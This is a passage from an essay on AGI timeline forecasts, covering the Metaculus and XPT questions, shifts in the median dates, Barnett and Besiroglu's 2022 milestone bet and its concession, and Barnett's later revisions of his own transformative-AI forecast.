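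The Samotsvety forecasters built on a Metaculus question with nearly the same pass rule. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, they raise the share of humans the AI has to beat from a fifth to a third, so with five humans it has to beat two. Their human opponent is also stronger, able to consult experts and to answer general and specialist questions better than 95% of the population. But their summary leaves out the two-hour minimum and the expert judges.

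They told their forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore annoying edge cases, so their average forecast of a 50% chance by 2041 is hard to compare with a forecast of Barnett's exact conditions. One reader objected that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and recommended Barnett's energy question as a clearer target.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its "advanced AI" question kept Barnett's two-hour Turing test, the exam and the programming problems, but replaced the model Ferrari with Aguirre's Atari game. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports a median forecast of 2060 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and 2046 among the experts.

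When the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for the full general AI question was 2040. The superforecasters' question had somewhat easier criteria, but they still gave a date 20 years later, so the difference in criteria can't explain the gap. The two groups must have disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

A survey after the tournament asked more directly about the consequences of AI. Superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly. They weren't rewarded for accuracy this time, and Hadshar points out that some of their answers were inconsistent. But the superforecasters who answered the survey had also given 2060 as the date for advanced AI, so they seem to have thought that an AI could pass most of Barnett's tests and still be a long way from replacing workers.

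## How the forecasts moved and how Barnett revised his own

When Aguirre's weakly general AI question opened in early 2020, forecasters expected such a system around 2050. By 2023 they expected one in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The forecast for Barnett's general AI question fell too, from 2040 in October 2022 to about 2033 in March 2023. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, wondered whether this was the "fire alarm" for AGI. Since then the medians have moved in both directions:

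| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| April 2026 | – | June 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

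The largest drop in the table, about 14 years on the weakly general question, happened within 2022. That spring, a forum user noticed that about 60 people had joined one of the AGI questions in a few days, raising its number of forecasters by a fifth. The user couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about recent research or were following the crowd. Under the site's current weighting, the newest 60 of 360 forecasts carry about four fifths of the total weight, so the newcomers could have caused most of a drop by themselves.

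Some of the later movement comes just from time passing. In July 2025 forecasters on Anthony Aguirre's question gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. A forecaster who learned only that it hadn't arrived by the December date would rescale the remaining 75% to 100%. The new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, which lies between May 2027 and May 2030. The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, so forecasters could have moved that far without any bad news about AI.

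By the same reasoning, the December 2026 forecast for general AI is more striking than it looks. The median is back at April 2030, where it stood in February 2025, when the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance by October 2026 and 75% by April 2038. If nothing but the date had changed, the median should have slipped to about 2033. Instead, the wait until the median date has shrunk from about 62 months to 40.

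In between, forecasters did become more pessimistic. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts from the Metaculus community and 14 other forecasters, most of them individual researchers. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. The sharpest recent change on Barnett's question came after that, between June and December. The key factors Metaculus lists on the question page include a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself explosively in 2027.

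Metaculus also changed the question's latest allowed date from 2199 to 2080 sometime between February 2025 and December 2026. This probably had little effect on the median, because forecasters had put only 1.7% of their probability after 2199 and three quarters of it before mid-2038.

### Do the dates fit together?

In another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In late October 2025 their median answer was 32.8 months. The same page showed a median of 17 October 2027 for Anthony Aguirre's question on when weakly general AI will arrive. Adding the two gives July 2030, almost three years before the June 2033 median for general AI. Forecasters therefore seem to expect superintelligence well before an AI that meets the general AI question's criteria, which include assembling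 a model Ferrari.

This mismatch used to be worse. A forum reader noticed that Metaculus forecasts put general AI in 2038, 11 years after the weak version, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Someone replied that people had already pointed out the inconsistency at least twice.

But medians don't add up like this. The range for the wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence was very lopsided, running from 9.46 to 135 months. When two waits are lopsided in this way, the median of their sum is usually longer than the sum of their medians.

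The median date for superintelligence depends on whether a long wait for weakly general AI means a long wait for the next stage too. If it always does, the medians add exactly and the date is July 2030. If the waits are independent, a rough calculation puts the date around 2033. That calculation treats each wait as log-normal, a common lopsided curve, and uses the spread of the July 2025 forecast for weakly general AI. The right assumption is probably somewhere in between, because whatever slows progress towards weakly general AI would often slow the next stage as well.

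Differences in definition explain a little of the gap between the forecasts. Barnett's question requires a robot and publicly reported test results, so a superintelligence might exist in a data centre for months before anyone showed that an AI could pass all four tests. The forecasters also differ. The superintelligence question had 332 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 for the general AI question, and people who take superintelligence seriously are probably more likely to answer a question about it.

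The forecasts are still somewhat inconsistent, because even 2033 would put superintelligence at about the same date as general AI, with no time to get from one to the other. But the real discrepancy is likely smaller than three years.

### The 2022 bet

In April 2022, when the AI forecasts were falling, a LessWrong post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called on the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that this was strongly overstated, and offered to bet up to $1,000. They would win if no more than one of seven milestones happened by the deadline.

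Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even on average, and Barnett said when he announced the bet that he expected to lose.

Critics thought the odds made the bet a poor answer to the post. Somebody who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that is profitable on average only if the chance of two milestones is above 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be near should find them much more likely than AGI. Others pointed out that money is of little use to a winner who expects a catastrophe. One suggested following the economist Bryan Caplan's bet about the end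 of the world, in which Caplan paid the pessimist immediately and would collect a larger sum later if the world survived.

Barnett's confidence fell within months. In June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had scored about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best published score had been 6.9%. Barnett then gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one. Those were the break-even points, so by his own estimate both bets had an expected value of zero.

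Barnett had also just looked through the MATH problems for the first time; before that, he had relied on what other people said about them. Many needed only a formula and some substitution. The old record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. He concluded that the dataset was easy and moved his AGI median by only a few years.

One of the people betting against him disagreed, arguing that if a little extra training could produce such a jump, existing models had been better at mathematics than anyone realised, which was a reason to expect AGI sooner. He offered a second bet that replaced MATH with something harder. Barnett declined, saying that his mistake had been carelessness and he didn't want to research a replacement.

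By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, commenters began telling him he had already lost. One cited a £900 million British supercomputer, although the milestone concerned the cost of a single training run. Barnett replied that he was considering paying early because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory. He conceded on 16 March and paid. He wrote that any win would probably come from a technicality. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023.

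Barnett also reviewed each milestone and said he was "quite shocked" at his own poor reasoning. The table compares his verdicts with what had happened by the 2026 deadline.

| Milestone | Barnett's verdict in hindsight | Met by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Scores were already rising fast, and guessing gets 25% | Doubtful, because of faulty virology questions |
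| A training run using over 10^30 operations or $1 billion of computing | Computing was doubling every six months, which would easily get there | Unclear on cost |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Yes, barring a dispute about training data |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Wrong programs could pass the tests | No known score |
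| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Others had exaggerated the difficulty | Yes |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed | "Fundamentally right" to doubt it | No known demonstration |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime | No known report from Tesla that qualifies |

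OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024 on a sample of 500 MATH problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had systems that solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The other side needed only two milestones, so Barnett was very probably right to concede the 2026 bet. He could have disputed the MATH result, since the terms exclude a result if any test problems were in the training data. A commenter had linked to a paper claiming evidence of this, though another doubted that it proved much. But Barnett had said he didn't want to win on this kind of technicality.

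Barnett's general AI question also uses MMLU and APPS for two of its four conditions. Its MMLU threshold for individual subjects is lower than the bet's and its programming problems are easier, so his criticisms apply at least as strongly. He opened his replacement question, which drops both benchmarks, in July 2022, the month after Google announced the MATH result. The timing suggests that the result led to the new question, though Barnett has not said so.

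The two milestones that required machines to act in the physical world held up best, and neither seems to have been met by the deadline. Barnett defended only the one about dishes.

### Barnett's own dates

Barnett lost the bet but still did not expect AI to transform the world within a few years. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he put his median for transformative AI at about 2047 and the single most likely year at about 2035. He dated its arrival to the first year in which world economic output grows more than 30% above its previous peak, or in which an event of similar importance occurs. His energy question also uses a 30% jump, but the forecasters' median two years later was 2082.

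Several things had changed Barnett's mind. Using ChatGPT convinced him that long chains of reasoning were much less of an obstacle for language models than he had thought. He did not think the model had major new abilities, so he attributed the change in his view to his own earlier ignorance. He had also underestimated how much companies might spend on training, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He gave some weight to almost everyone else moving their dates closer.

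Barnett had also built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037. He trusted it more than his intuition, but his own median was ten years later because he allowed for deliberate slowdowns, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole way of thinking was wrong. If none of these applied, he would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039. These possible delays also explain why his median was so much later than his most likely year.

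After Barnett conceded, a reader argued that he should revise his forecast again. The reader said the bet was supposed to test whether dangerous AI was three to seven years away, so having lost it, Barnett should now expect such AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that people use "AGI" for very different things. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median forecast had moved over the previous two years from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms human life, from about 2070 to 2047. He said software could be very impressive and still take decades to change the world, because of regulation or war, for example.

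Barnett has the stronger argument here. Meeting few milestones would have counted against the claim in the alarm post, but both sides should have expected easy ones to be met. Still, he can't dismiss every surprise by saying the tests were easy. He has said he was wrong about what language models could do, and he moved his date for a transformed world by 23 years.

In March 2025 Barnett discussed his forecasts with Ege Erdil, then a colleague at Epoch AI. *Disagreements on AGI timelines* compares their median forecasts for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Barnett expected this in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in about 35. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett said 20 years or slightly more, which means 2045 or a little later.

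That is almost the date he had given in December 2022. The Metaculus median for his general AI question had meanwhile moved from 2040 to 2030. Barnett thought AI might be capable of producing 30% growth in 10 to 15 years or less, but he was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would produce it. If that chance is 75%, the probability of 30% growth reaches 50% only when the probability of having the capability reaches two thirds, so the median date for the growth has to be later than the median date for the capability.

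Barnett also challenged Erdil with a version of the argument that readers had used on him. He asked why a forecaster whose revisions always go in the same direction doesn't "update all the way" at once, since a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his dates often enough to show a bias. Barnett said that he had started with a date in the late 21st century, so his own record is open to the same challenge.

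The conversation also suggests why Barnett might still want a physical test for general AI. He and Erdil argued that abilities nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, may be especially hard for machines because evolution has had so long to perfect them. Barnett's example of a reasonable benchmark was assembling IKEA furniture, a task similar to assembling the model Ferrari in his 2020 question. He also described an AI agent that kept getting stuck on web pages because it couldn't work out how to reach the next one.

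Three weeks later, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) said Besiroglu and Erdil expected AGI in 2045 or later. FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception to the general move towards earlier forecasts between 2023 and 2025, so losing the same bet doesn't seem to have made him expect AGI much sooner either.

By then the three men had founded Mechanize. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi thinks the founders are wrong to believe AGI is relatively far off, but he says this belief helps explain why they thought the company was a good idea. Barnett gives another reason in his Effective Altruism Forum comments, where he argues that faster AI could save many people alive today, including members of his own family, and that the long-term case for delay is too uncertain to outweigh this. He still wants companies to balance speed against safety.

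In Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of lines of code. They expected a shortage of realistic training environments to hold back further progress. Mechanize builds such environments for AI laboratories, starting with software engineering.

Barnett does not appear to have published a new median since March 2025, so it is unclear whether the events of 2026 have changed his view as much as they changed the forecast on his question. Aguirre does not appear to have commented publicly on changes in the forecast on his question.
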